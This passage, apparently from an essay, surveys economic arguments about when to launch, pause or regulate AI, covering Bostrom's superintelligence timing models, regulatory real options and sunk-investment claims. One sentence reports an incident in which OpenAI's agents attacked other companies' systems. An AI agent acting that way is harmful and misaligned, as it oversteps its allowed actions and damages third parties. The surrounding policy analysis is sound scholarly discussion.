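Which assumption is more realistic depends on the harm. Gans accepts that laboratory testing works well for products that behave the same in the laboratory as in the world, as many drugs and building materials do. He expects it to work less well when the effects depend on how people respond. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but change behaviour once millions of people use it. Early tests can also make a technology look worse than it is. In schools, generative AI may at first make assessment harder and discourage students, and only later give them new ways to learn, so a regulator relying on early tests might hold back a useful technology. Acemoglu and Lensman drew the opposite lesson from chatbots in schools, because they doubted that schools could remove the chatbots later.

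Gans's conclusion also depends on his assumption that learning is proportional to use. With a tenth of the economy using AI, the planner has only a 10 percent chance of noticing harm. If a trial in a few hundred schools would reveal most harms, learning would be a reason for the trial but not for rapid adoption everywhere. Discovering harm early helps only if people can still respond. The harms Gans has in mind are lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which he considers similar to those of earlier information technologies. His argument is weak for harms that are catastrophic the first time they occur.

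Gans suggests that governments fund several different AI designs to make it easier to respond to harm. Otherwise, by the time harm appears, the dominant design may be too far ahead for anyone to switch. He cites nuclear power, where military criteria determined the early choice of reactor and the industry then stayed with it. He also notes that countries can learn from each other's experience, which gives each a reason to let others go first.

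Experience with AI so far offers some support for learning from use. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, think the public call in 2023 for a pause on training larger models looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked other companies' systems. That incident fits both sides of the argument, since running the agents revealed a danger but also harmed other companies.

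### The cost of waiting in lives

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the second argument. Bostrom is a philosopher known for his work on the risk of human extinction, including from superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and he still takes that risk seriously. But he points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. He therefore compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Critics of AI development had compared it to Russian roulette, in which the player gives up nothing by refusing to play.

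His first calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have on average about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, the yearly chance of dying would be about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

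(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97 percent.

The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If a successful launch extended remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, Bostrom's threshold would be 33 percent. The result also assumes that a year of life centuries from now is worth as much as next year. At a discount rate of 3 percent, which Bostrom uses in later models, the remaining 40 years are worth about 18 years today and the 1,400 years are worth about 33, so the threshold falls to 44 percent.

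### How long to wait for safer AI

Few people propose never building superintelligence, and in Bostrom's next model the launch can happen at any time. Safety research reduces the risk of disaster by a fixed percentage each year, while people continue to die at the usual rate. Let P be the current risk and k the rate at which it falls. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40, and m₁ the rate after a successful one, 1/1,400. Bostrom's assumptions imply that waiting is worthwhile as long as

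kP > m₀(1 − P) − m₁.

The left side is the yearly reduction in the risk of disaster. On the right, m₀(1 − P) is the chance of dying during a year's wait for a launch that would have succeeded. The small m₁ allows for the year of ordinary life people enjoy while waiting.

If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting removes 5 percentage points of risk and loses the equivalent of about 1.2. After 9.4 years the risk is down to 19 percent. Another year of waiting would remove about 2 points and lose about as much, so the launch should happen then.

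The waiting times below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The second column follows from the formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is at or below | Wait if it starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None | Never launch |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
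| 50% | 3% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. When progress is very slow, a year of waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur during that year, so people might as well accept the risk now. Very fast progress soon makes the risk small, which leaves little reason to keep waiting. The longest waits occur when the risk starts high and falls slowly, but still fast enough to justify the deaths during the delay.

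Bostrom says that his refinements do not overturn this pattern, but some recommended dates change a lot. If the risk is 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, the basic model recommends launching immediately, while adding a 3 percent discount rate makes the best wait 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life today, the best wait is zero again, and if people value each extra year less than the one before, it is 4.4 years. When the risk falls by half every year, the same changes keep the wait between 3.2 and 3.9 years. The advice is therefore least stable for people who expect slow progress on safety, and nobody has measured how fast the risk is falling.

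Using the average of 40 years also obscures a conflict between people with different life expectancies. Suppose again that the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. By the same formula, someone with ten years left to live should want to wait about four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait about 13 years. Bostrom acknowledges that the old and the sick have reason to favour an earlier date than the young and healthy. He argues that giving priority to the worst off would probably mean launching sooner.

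### Pausing late and testing

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. In one scenario, the system already exists and the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent a year for five years and 2 percent a year after that. With a starting risk of 5 percent, the best pause is 3.6 months. At 20 or 50 percent it is 1.3 years, and at 80 percent or more it is 6.3 years.

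Each of these pauses ends exactly when a phase ends, so their lengths mostly reflect the schedule that Bostrom assumed. A 1.3-year pause would reduce a 50 percent risk to 26 percent, and launching at that point is optimal in the model because further progress would be slow.

In another scenario, the system would normally be five years away, and safety research makes only moderate progress until it arrives. If the starting risk is 20 or 50 percent, the best plan is to skip the five-year wait, if that were possible, and pause for 1.3 years once the system exists. Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

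This plan combines learning by doing with learning by waiting. Developers have to build the system to learn about it, but they can then study it without releasing it. Amodei believes for a similar reason that a pause in 2023 would have left researchers with little to study. The plan requires the developer to keep control of the system throughout the pause and to resist using it. Bostrom notes that the leading company is at most a few months ahead of its rivals, a lead shorter than many of the pauses he recommends.

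His last model adds safety tests. The starting risk is now unknown and equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, with an average of 50. Researchers run a test each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. If the system already exists, the first test comes after about two months, when the average risk is 40 percent. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers the estimate to about 24 percent and a failure raises it to about 64 percent.

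With such tests, deciding whether to launch or wait based on the results so far works better than any fixed date. In the scenario where the system already exists, the average wait under the best such rule is 1.4 years if the true initial risk is 1 percent, 4.9 years if it is 50 percent and 8.9 years if it is 99 percent. Compared with the best fixed date, the tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 23 to 21 percent. In a variant where later safety work goes faster, they shorten the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raise the risk at launch. In both cases, people are about 3 to 4 percent better off on average.

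These gains are small partly because Bostrom assumes that tests are infrequent and cannot reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk. He adds that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results, which is also a general condition for option value.

### Whose interests the calculation counts

All of Bostrom's models count only the interests of people alive today, so they treat human extinction only as the loss of the years those people had left. In comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic applies the same reasoning to earlier generations, which he thinks would have had to gamble humanity's future on slim hopes of immortality. Under the go/no-go calculation, a generation offered a 5 percent chance of 1,400-year lives and a 95 percent chance of extinction should indeed have accepted, since 5 percent of 1,400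 years is 70 years, more than its average member had left.

Bostrom replies that he does not think this is the right standard all things considered, but sees it as one part of a more complex view. He has analysed the interests of future generations in earlier papers. He also thinks that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people. The critic accepts that governments give future people less weight. But the models give no weight to whether anyone comes after us, which is very different from valuing future people less.

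The go/no-go threshold, the highest risk at which people would go ahead with superintelligence, depends on how much they value humanity's survival. Suppose each person values it as much as the rest of their own life, and that humanity would survive without superintelligence. This concern lowers the threshold only from 97 to 94 percent, because the 1,400 years of life at stake outweigh almost everything else. With a 3 percent discount rate, the same concern lowers it from 44 to 28 percent. Someone who values humanity's survival at 12,200 years of their own life, undiscounted, would accept a risk of at most 10 percent.

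A second objection draws on a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk can also be read as the expected share of the population that dies. Critics reply that his threshold would then accept a launch certain to kill 96 percent of humanity so that the remaining 4 percent could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous, yet if chance decides who dies, each person faces the same odds as in Bostrom's gamble. For anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, the certain killing is better than the gamble, because the survivors could rebuild.

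Bostrom answers that the calculation shows only when life expectancy rises, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. It leaves out how gains and losses are distributed, and he sees a possible moral difference between killing people and allowing technology to advance. These replies are fair, but in making them he concedes that an increase in life expectancy cannot justify a launch by itself. His more elaborate models have the same weakness because they also evaluate each person's prospects separately, and in several of them launching is the best choice at a risk of about 20 percent.

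The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom also ignores what living people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He criticizes Bostrom for never mentioning consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence. The surgery analogy is weakest here, because a patient decides about their own operation, while whoever launches superintelligence would decide for everyone. Bostrom replies to a similar comment that patients still benefit from an analysis of the risks, whoever makes the final decision.

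Bostrom cautions that his analysis of the models "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". He writes that nobody controls when superintelligence arrives, and that attempts to influence the date have other effects, including the many ways a badly designed pause could backfire. Haggstrom worries that policymakers will treat the analysis as policy advice anyway.

### Small trials that teach without committing

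When some things can be learned only through use, but full adoption is hard to undo, a small trial may be better than waiting or adopting fully. Tewari analyses this choice for a firm that can deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait. Deploying earns money immediately, but the installed system captures only part of the next improvement in AI. A pilot earns nothing now, but the firm learns how to prepare its data, train its staff and check the results, and it can still deploy later or stop.

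In his example, the quality of AI is 1 today and uncertain next period. Deploying a system costs 2 and earns the firm's skill multiplied by the quality of the AI. The firm starts with a skill of 0.8, so if it waits, it will deploy next period only if quality exceeds 2.5. A pilot costs 0.12 and raises skill to 1.2, so the firm will then deploy if quality exceeds 1.67. The table gives the value of each choice.

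| Expected quality next period | Share of the improvement that a system installed now captures | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.10 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.16 |

The pilot is best when the installed system would soon be out of date, and in that case its advantage grows with the expected pace of AI progress. If the firm can upgrade cheaply, it should deploy immediately. Expecting rapid progress is therefore a reason to start learning early, but it justifies an early commitment only in some cases.

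In the first row, what the firm learns from a pilot is worth 0.22, so it should pay no more than that for the pilot. Tewari warns that a polished demonstration may teach the firm nothing it can use with the next model. He also wants firms to decide in advance what result would lead them to deploy and what would lead them to stop, because a pilot without such a rule can continue indefinitely.

The model is about firms' profits, its numbers are illustrative, and Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI. Parts of the model still apply to governments. A ministry testing AI in a few benefit offices should also know which later decision the trial will inform and what result would end it. It can write contracts that let it change suppliers, which makes early adoption less of a commitment. Tewari suggests that governments support shared evaluation, common standards and training.

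Other parts do not apply to regulation. A firm's pilot builds skill in using AI, whereas a regulator mainly needs to learn about harm, and the model leaves out harm to anyone outside the firm. A firm can lose at most what it spends on a pilot, but a public trial can injure people who never agreed to it. Some harms also appear only at scale, as Gans argues, so a small trial would miss them.

Companies may also run trials that are shorter than the public needs. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models an AI company that gives defenders against cyberattacks access to a new model before attackers can use it. The company weighs its own cost of delay against the defenders' welfare, so it may release the model too soon. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares four policies: such a head start, controlled access, publishing the model's weights with safeguards, and publishing them with few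 restrictions. Each is best under some conditions. Withholding a model delays only those who cannot get similar capabilities elsewhere, which weakens the case for withholding, but the possibility of irreversible losses can reverse the ranking. A head start for defenders resembles a pilot only until the weights are published, because the developer can no longer withdraw the model after that.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a version of gradual commitment for governments. In their model, people learn about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting, and nobody can scale it back down. The firm that controls the technology may know more than the regulator, and it cares less about the harm or more about the gains than society does. Under their proposal, the regulator limits how far the firm may scale up in each period and adjusts that limit as information arrives. The firm may scale up more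 slowly than the limit allows.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that if the regulator sets the limit at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, society does at least as well as under that direct control, whatever the firm privately learns. The firm is more reckless than the regulator, so if it stops below the limit, it has seen something bad enough that society would want it to stop too. Their policy is the only one with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. The proof assumes that the regulator can enforce the limit, and they leave open how to monitor it, where to set it and who should decide.

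## The case for waiting before regulating

A law can be as hard to undo as the technology it governs, because companies cannot recover what they have spent on complying and legislatures find it hard to repeal laws. Several American think tanks therefore apply the theory of irreversible investment to regulation itself. Acemoglu and Lensman would slow the technology while people learn about it, but the think tanks would let it advance and slow lawmaking instead.

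### The regulator's real option

In *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) argues that in young markets it is often better to wait and see where problems arise. He starts from the common complaint that AI moves fast and government moves slowly, which most people see as a reason to hurry. In his terms, regulators own a real option because they can act now or hold their authority in reserve until they have new information. He would judge a rule by its immediate net benefits and by how much flexibility it leaves for later.

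Rinehart argues that AI would still be subject to the law while policymakers wait. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on it, and notes that consumer protection, discrimination and product recall law already apply. He gives the same answer to critics who think the risks are too great to wait, and writes that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". That claim is the weakest part of his case, because detecting a danger helps only if someone can still stop it.

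The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) calls this policy strategic forbearance and offers a precedent. Under a 2004 law, Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration for nearly two decades from writing safety rules for people on commercial spaceflights, unless a serious incident occurred. The agency still licensed launches and investigated accidents, and operators had to explain the risks in writing and obtain each passenger's consent. ICLE credits the law with helping a new industry grow while the agency collected data for later rules, and uses this history to argue that forbearance doesn't mean doing nothing. The comparison suits AI products that mainly endanger the people who choose to use them better than it suits cyberattacks or disinformation, whose victims have not consented to the risk.

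Keeping the government's options open also hurts companies, because they do not know what rules they will face. Rinehart accepts this and thinks it explains why Meta supports a federal law on children's apps, since one clear rule would cost less than many state laws and lawsuits. He still prefers uncertainty to a badly designed law.

Removing the uncertainty also costs the government something. *Providing Certainty* (Choi, Schlom and Zhu, 2026) shows this for subsidies. In its example, a firm can invest 6 now or one period later. It earns 1 in each period once it has invested, plus a subsidy. Each unit of subsidy will cost the government either 1 or 2, with equal probability, and everyone learns which before the second period. The cheapest plan pays 8 if subsidies turn out to be cheap and nothing if they turn out to be expensive, at an expected cost of 4. But if the government cannot tie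 payment to when the firm invests, the firm will wait to see which subsidy it will get. To stop it from waiting, the government must promise 5 in the cheap case and 3 in the expensive one, which raises the expected cost to 5.5. Promising stable AI rules would similarly bring earlier investment but make policy less responsive to events.

### Pindyck's two irreversibilities

The think tanks emphasise the costs of regulating. Pindyck's *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (working paper 1998, journal version 2000) also considers the damage that a rule might prevent. When a government makes power stations install equipment to clean their exhaust, nobody can recover the money spent on it. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis overlooks this reason to wait, so it approves some policies too soon. But pollution can also do permanent damage, and preventing it by acting early brings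 what Pindyck calls a sunk benefit. Ordinary analysis overlooks this too, and can therefore reject policies that should go ahead.

In his numerical example, a government can end emissions of 300,000 tons a year at a sunk cost of $2 billion. Each ton already in the environment does $20 of harm a year, a figure that moves at random with a volatility of 20 percent. The government should act once the yearly harm per ton reaches

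[b/(b − 1)] · k · r · (r + s).

Here k is the cost of ending one ton of yearly emissions, about $6,667. The discount rate r is 4 percent, and the share s of the pollutant that disperses each year is 2 percent. McDonald and Siegel derived the multiple b/(b − 1) for investments, and it equals 2 at this volatility.

The threshold for acting is $16 under ordinary analysis, which leaves out the multiple, and $32 under the full rule. At the current $20, acting would bring a net gain of $0.5 billion, but keeping the option to act later is worth $0.78 billion.

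In the formula, s reflects how permanent the damage is. If none of the pollutant ever dispersed, the threshold would fall from $32 to about $21. If 10 percent dispersed each year, it would rise to about $75.

In Pindyck's models, more uncertainty always favours more delay, though the effect is smaller when damage lasts longer. He argues that adopting a policy commits society to a whole future of spending, while a short delay adds only a short period of emissions. The argument depends on his assumption that the policy's entire cost is sunk, which he concedes may be extreme. He also describes a model by the economist Charles Kolstad in which policy has no sunk cost and faster learning is a reason to pollute less at first. When Kolstad makes the cost partly sunk, uncertainty can favour either delay or earlier action.

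*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) applies a similar analysis to climate policy. Waiting can be best when people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a risk of soon passing a tipping point favour early action. AI may be closer to the second case. Delaying climate policy by a year adds one year's emissions to a slowly growing stock, but during a year's delay in regulating AI, a developer could publish the weights of a dangerous model, which cannot be undone.

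### An invented example for an AI rule

Suppose a proposed AI rule would cost companies 100, none of it recoverable. There is a 40 percent chance that the harm it targets is serious, and the government will learn within a year whether it is. If it is, the rule would prevent damage of 300 after the first year, and passing it now would also prevent any damage during that year. If it isn't, the rule would prevent nothing. These numbers are made up and not discounted.

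| Damage during the first year, if the harm is serious | Pass the rule now | Pass it now, if repeal would save half the cost | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| 50 | 40 | 70 | 80 |
| 150 | 80 | 110 | 80 |
| 250 | 120 | 150 | 80 |

Waiting saves companies the cost of 100 if the rule turns out to be unnecessary, an average saving of 60. But if the harm is serious, waiting also allows the first year's damage. When the cost is fully sunk, the average saving equals the average damage if serious harm would cause first-year damage of 150. If it would cause more, the government should act now.

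If the government would repeal an unnecessary rule and companies would then avoid half the cost, the balance falls to 75. Much of the cost of real AI rules may be avoidable. A company cannot recover what it spent redesigning a product, but it can stop paying for yearly audits once the rule ends. Pindyck counts such yearly spending as sunk only because he assumes the policy is permanent. An expiry date therefore weakens the case for delaying a rule, and ICLE itself recommends expiry dates and regular reviews for AI regulation.

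### Radical optionality

The figure of 80 for waiting assumes that the government will learn the truth and then act at once. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock 2026), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that neither will happen unless governments start preparing now. It recommends that governments avoid overregulating in the short term while they build the capacity to regulate well later.

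Winter and Bullock's argument has four assumptions. Transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution, may arrive within ten years. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. Some government oversight is inevitable because it would have military uses. The institutions to provide that oversight will take years to build. In a preview of the essay, they listed a fifth assumption, that the benefits will probably outweigh the risks. They dropped it from the final version, and the argument works without it, since pessimists have at least as much reason to want a competent government.

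Winter and Bullock would hold back on detailed rules because governments are bad at predicting technology and their rules are hard to change. Their example is California's SB 1047, a bill vetoed in 2024 that would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the bill's threshold would have required a new law, whereas an agency could have updated its own definition much faster. Winter and Bullock also favour conditional rules, which take effect only if a specified event occurs.

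Most of the measures Winter and Bullock want now would give governments information. Companies would publish their safety policies, report more sensitive matters confidentially and later submit to audits. Winter and Bullock estimate that an abandoned federal reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The measures would also protect employees who report dangers even when nobody has broken a law. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities, and they think a company could probably have released such a model without warning and without breaking any law. This is also a counterexample to Rinehart's confidence in existing law.

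The remaining measures are government testing of models, information sharing with allies, security standards against the theft of model weights, and hiring, which Winter and Bullock consider the most important. The British government gives its AI Security Institute about ten times as much money as its American counterpart receives.

The strategy is "radical" because of how much it would spend. They argue that the stakes are high enough for governments to spend almost without limit on preparation, even on a measure with a 95 percent chance of being wasted. The invented example shows how valuable preparation can be. Suppose the government waits, the harm proves serious, and half of the later damage occurs before an unprepared agency can enforce anything. Waiting is then worth 20 instead of 80, so preparation that prevents this delay is worth 60. Their argument for spending holds only if the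 money buys useful capacity. Hiring more people does little good if the new staff cannot get information from the companies.

Winter and Bullock apply the same reasoning to state laws and disagree with ICLE, which wants Congress to override state rules on how companies design and train models. ICLE is concerned about cost, and cites an estimate that differing state privacy laws would cost firms more than $1 trillion over ten years. Winter and Bullock reply that overriding state laws is itself hard to undo, because Congress passes so few laws (27 in 2023). They therefore opposed a 2025 proposal to ban state AI regulation for ten years, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. They want Congress to choose a federal approach first and then override only the state laws that conflict with it. A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 proposed a shorter override of three years (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose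 AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The time limit reduces the country's losses if the override proves to be a mistake.

### Rules that governments can revise

Rinehart's option ends when the government passes a rule. Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, treat regulation as an investment that includes options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. They think standard cost-benefit analysis works poorly for AI rules because the costs and benefits are so uncertain and the harm could be nearly existential. Given that possibility, they favour erring on the side of caution, in line with the precautionary principle, which supports acting against a serious threat before its danger is certain. But they also want governments to monitor each rule and reconsider it when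 new evidence arrives.

Real-options theory can thus support cautious early regulation as well as delay. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends regular review as the default for new technologies. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adjustable limits on scaling up are an example of this approach.

Winter and Bullock accept a precautionary principle that weighs the costs of regulating, but reject the extreme version that bans anything not yet proven safe. They also doubt that revision is as easy as the adaptive approach requires. If legislatures rarely reopen their rules, the options to revise and abandon are worth little, and Rinehart's argument for delay regains much of its strength.

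### What happens while governments wait

Technology keeps developing while a government collects evidence. The scholar David Collingridge described the resulting dilemma, which *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies to AI. A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody can foresee the need. By the time the need is plain, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. A government that waits may therefore still have the legal power to act but find it much more expensive to use.

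Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, add that demands for more evidence can serve the industry that would face the rules. They cite the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. They propose that the first rules should help governments find and study risks. A reporting requirement of this kind produces the information that makes it worthwhile to wait on later rules, so option value theory gives little reason to delay it.

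Defenders of waiting can reply that early rules become entrenched too. ICLE warns that rigid rules can shape an industry long after they are obsolete, and says telecommunications rules in the 1980s and 1990s delayed digital networks and mobile phones. This argument is reasonable for detailed design requirements but much weaker against reporting rules, which leave companies free to build what they like.

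Libertarians have a different worry about preparation, which is that an agency with new powers may look for reasons to use them. Bullock (2026), in a shorter version of the argument, admits that he cannot rule this out, but answers that public demand for regulation may surge anyway, and that companies would then be better off with a government able to respond in a competent, targeted way. In the full essay, he and Winter rely on oversight by elected officials and leave out broader emergency powers, which a government could turn against its opponents.

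People who want strict rules now object that preparation is too weak. Bullock replies that it is still better than the status quo, and he and Winter think it is far more likely to become law than a treaty banning frontier development. Neither point shows that preparation will be enough if serious harm comes soon.

Governments can also lose capacity. One reader replied to Bullock that a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 had ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which has handled much American technology regulation. The reader said this makes it hard to build an expert staff. If so, waiting is riskier under Rinehart's plan as well, because he counts on such agencies to enforce existing law.

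Even a capable government has to decide when to stop waiting. Winter and Bullock say it should act once regulation is clearly needed to address an intolerable risk, but they acknowledge that people will disagree about when that is. Their conditional rules could settle part of this in advance, if legislators can agree on the triggering event.

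## The case that too much has been invested to stop

By the time a government decides to restrict AI, the economy may depend on it. Some American officials have used this dependence as an argument against slowing down. They usually say that stopping would cause a recession, which is a claim about the future rather than an appeal to sunk costs. The claim has some truth in it, but the figures they quote greatly exaggerate the danger.

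### What officials have said

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI until March 2026, said in November 2025 that a reversal of AI investment would risk a recession, and added, "We can't afford to go backwards". He cited a newspaper report that AI investment had produced nearly half of US GDP growth in the first half of the year. Some readers thought he was preparing the ground for a bailout of AI companies. A day later, according to Asianet Newsable, he replied that he opposed bailouts and did not think the companies needed one.

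Sacks went further in May 2026, after leaving his post, writing that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy" and that AI had supplied 75 percent of growth in the first quarter. Bove (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*, adds that Sacks had made a similar case in office, warning technology executives and lawmakers that slowing AI would damage growth.

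By September Sacks was less worried about a slowdown, as long as the companies chose it themselves. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks told the two companies to go ahead and slow down without asking for anything in return. He also said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). These remarks are compatible with what he said in May if two leading companies can slow down while investment in AI continues, but in that case slowing AI is very different from halting the economy.

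Trump has used two arguments. In September he complained that critics of AI were "bringing up things that won't happen", as quoted in AFP's *Trump Slams Artificial Intelligence Critics As 'Negative Forces'* (2026). This argument denies the danger, and would apply equally if nobody had invested anything. His second argument was economic. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, resigned on 12 November 2026 after a personal scandal, and AI shares fell sharply. Trump pressed the board to take him back, writing that the country needed Huang for the success of "the American Economy", and the board reinstated him on 23 November. *'Totally involved': Trump says 'I convinced' Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Gioino, 2026) reports that when an interviewer asked Trump whether the market's fall had influenced him, he said "Probably so", but gave more weight to the long term.

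Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to halt the construction of data centres, rejects the argument. When an interviewer suggested that this would cause an immediate recession, he replied that the companies should have thought of that before putting so much money into a technology that their own leaders call dangerous. "Reap what you sow," he added. Bolt (2026), in *Sanders Admits AI Data Center Ban Could Cause a Recession*, treats the reply as an admission. But Sanders grants only that AI has a significant effect on the economy in the remarks quoted by Tangermann (2026) in *Bernie Sanders Says He Wants to Stop AI Data Centers*.

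His reply is reasonable for shareholders but a poor answer to an electrician who would lose work in a recession and had no say in what the companies spent.

### The argument from future costs

The best version of Sacks's argument is based on what would happen next if the government stopped the companies, not on what they have already spent. The most direct effect would be on current demand. *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* (Madhani and Rugaber, 2026) reports that the biggest technology firms have spent roughly $800 billion this year on data centres and equipment. Much of the construction work, which has raised the wages of electricians and plumbers, would end.

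Share prices would probably fall too, because they reflect the profits that investors expect from AI. Shareholders spend more when they feel richer and less when they feel poorer, which economists call the wealth effect. Madhani and Rugaber note that the richest tenth of American families own about 85 percent of stock wealth. Those families would therefore lose the most, but other people would also lose their jobs when those families spent less.

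Contracts and loans could go bad as well, and this danger has grown quickly. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, puts the cost of a one-gigawatt AI campus at about $41 billion. Five companies, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, made capital expenditures of about $97 billion between them in 2020, and by 2025 their yearly total had more than quadrupled, to over $400 billion. He expects the 2026 total to exceed $800 billion, which for the first time would be more than the cash their operations bring in. Companies are therefore turning to leases, joint ventures and private loans. In a typical case, a developer borrows to build a data centre for a single tenant. If the tenant no longer needs it, the lender is left with a claim on a building and chips of uncertain resale value.

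How far such losses would spread depends on how the investment was financed. The Economic Policy Institute's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.* (early 2026) compares two earlier crashes. Investors had financed the internet boom mostly by buying shares, so when companies failed in 2001, shareholders lost their money and the damage largely stopped there. The housing boom had relied on borrowing, so in 2008 one default led to another. The institute found that companies were still paying for most AI investment out of profits, and saw little sign of a coming financial crisis. Van Nieuwerburgh's figures suggest that this reassurance is already out of date for the largest companies, although they do not show that a crisis is likely.

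### The obsolescing bargain

A sudden halt might also discourage future investors, including those in other industries. The economist Raymond Vernon described the underlying problem, which he called the obsolescing bargain, in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a study of multinational companies. A country that wants a foreign company to open a mine has to offer good terms, because the company can go elsewhere. Once the company has dug the mine, it cannot take it away, so the government can raise taxes or rewrite the contract.

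Suppose that, in today's money, a data centre costs 100 to build, will bring in 130 after running costs, and could be sold for 30. Before construction, the government can tax away at most 30, since the investor will not build for less than 100. After construction, it can take almost 100, since the investor will keep the data centre running as long as this brings in more than the 30 from selling it.

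Investors can foresee this, and will build only if they put the probability that the government takes 100 below 30 percent. A 10 percent chance raises the amount the data centre must earn to be worth building from 100 to about 108, and a 20 percent chance raises it to about 118. A government that strands one group of investors may therefore have to offer later ones better terms or do without some useful projects.

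This is a real drawback, but its size depends on why the government intervened. A government that seizes profits because it can is breaking a promise, whereas one that stops a project because it has become clearly dangerous is responding to a risk that investors ought to have considered. Suppose a data centre costs 100 to build and has an even chance of proving too dangerous to run. If it is worth 130 when safe and 30 when not, it is worth 80 on average and nobody should build it. But if the government has promised to cover any loss, the investor receives either 130 or 100, an average of 115, and will build it anyway. Some deterrence is therefore desirable. Sanders's remark that companies should have thought about the danger first makes the same point.

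Governments can reduce the unwanted part of the deterrence by announcing in advance what would make them intervene. The conditional rules that Winter and Bullock recommend would do this, because investors could account for the triggering event before they build.

In Vernon's account, spending the money weakens the investor. Sacks's argument implies the opposite, that the more AI companies have spent, the less the government can risk restraining them. Both can be true because the government has power over existing data centres, but the companies still control their future spending, on which jobs and share prices now depend. Van Nieuwerburgh projects investment of about $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. The five companies' capital expenditures for 2025 and 2026 come to roughly $1.2 trillion, and some of that has gone to other purposes or other countries. Most of the projected investment is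 therefore not sunk and need not be treated as settled.

### Share of growth and share of output

Sacks confuses AI's share of growth with its share of output when he compares stopping AI to halting the whole economy. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that the American economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025 without investment in information-processing equipment and software. This investment accounted for 92 percent of growth but only 4 percent of GDP, according to Slashdot's *Without Data Centers, GDP Growth Was 0.1% in the First Half*.

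Suppose an economy has an output of 100, of which 4 is investment of this kind. Over a year, that investment rises by 0.92 and everything else by 0.08. The investment has supplied 92 percent of growth but is still less than 5 percent of output. If it had stayed at 4, the economy would have stagnated rather than collapsed. If it had fallen to zero, the direct loss would have been about 5 percent of output, before allowing for imports. That would be a serious loss, but its size can't be calculated from the 92 percent figure.

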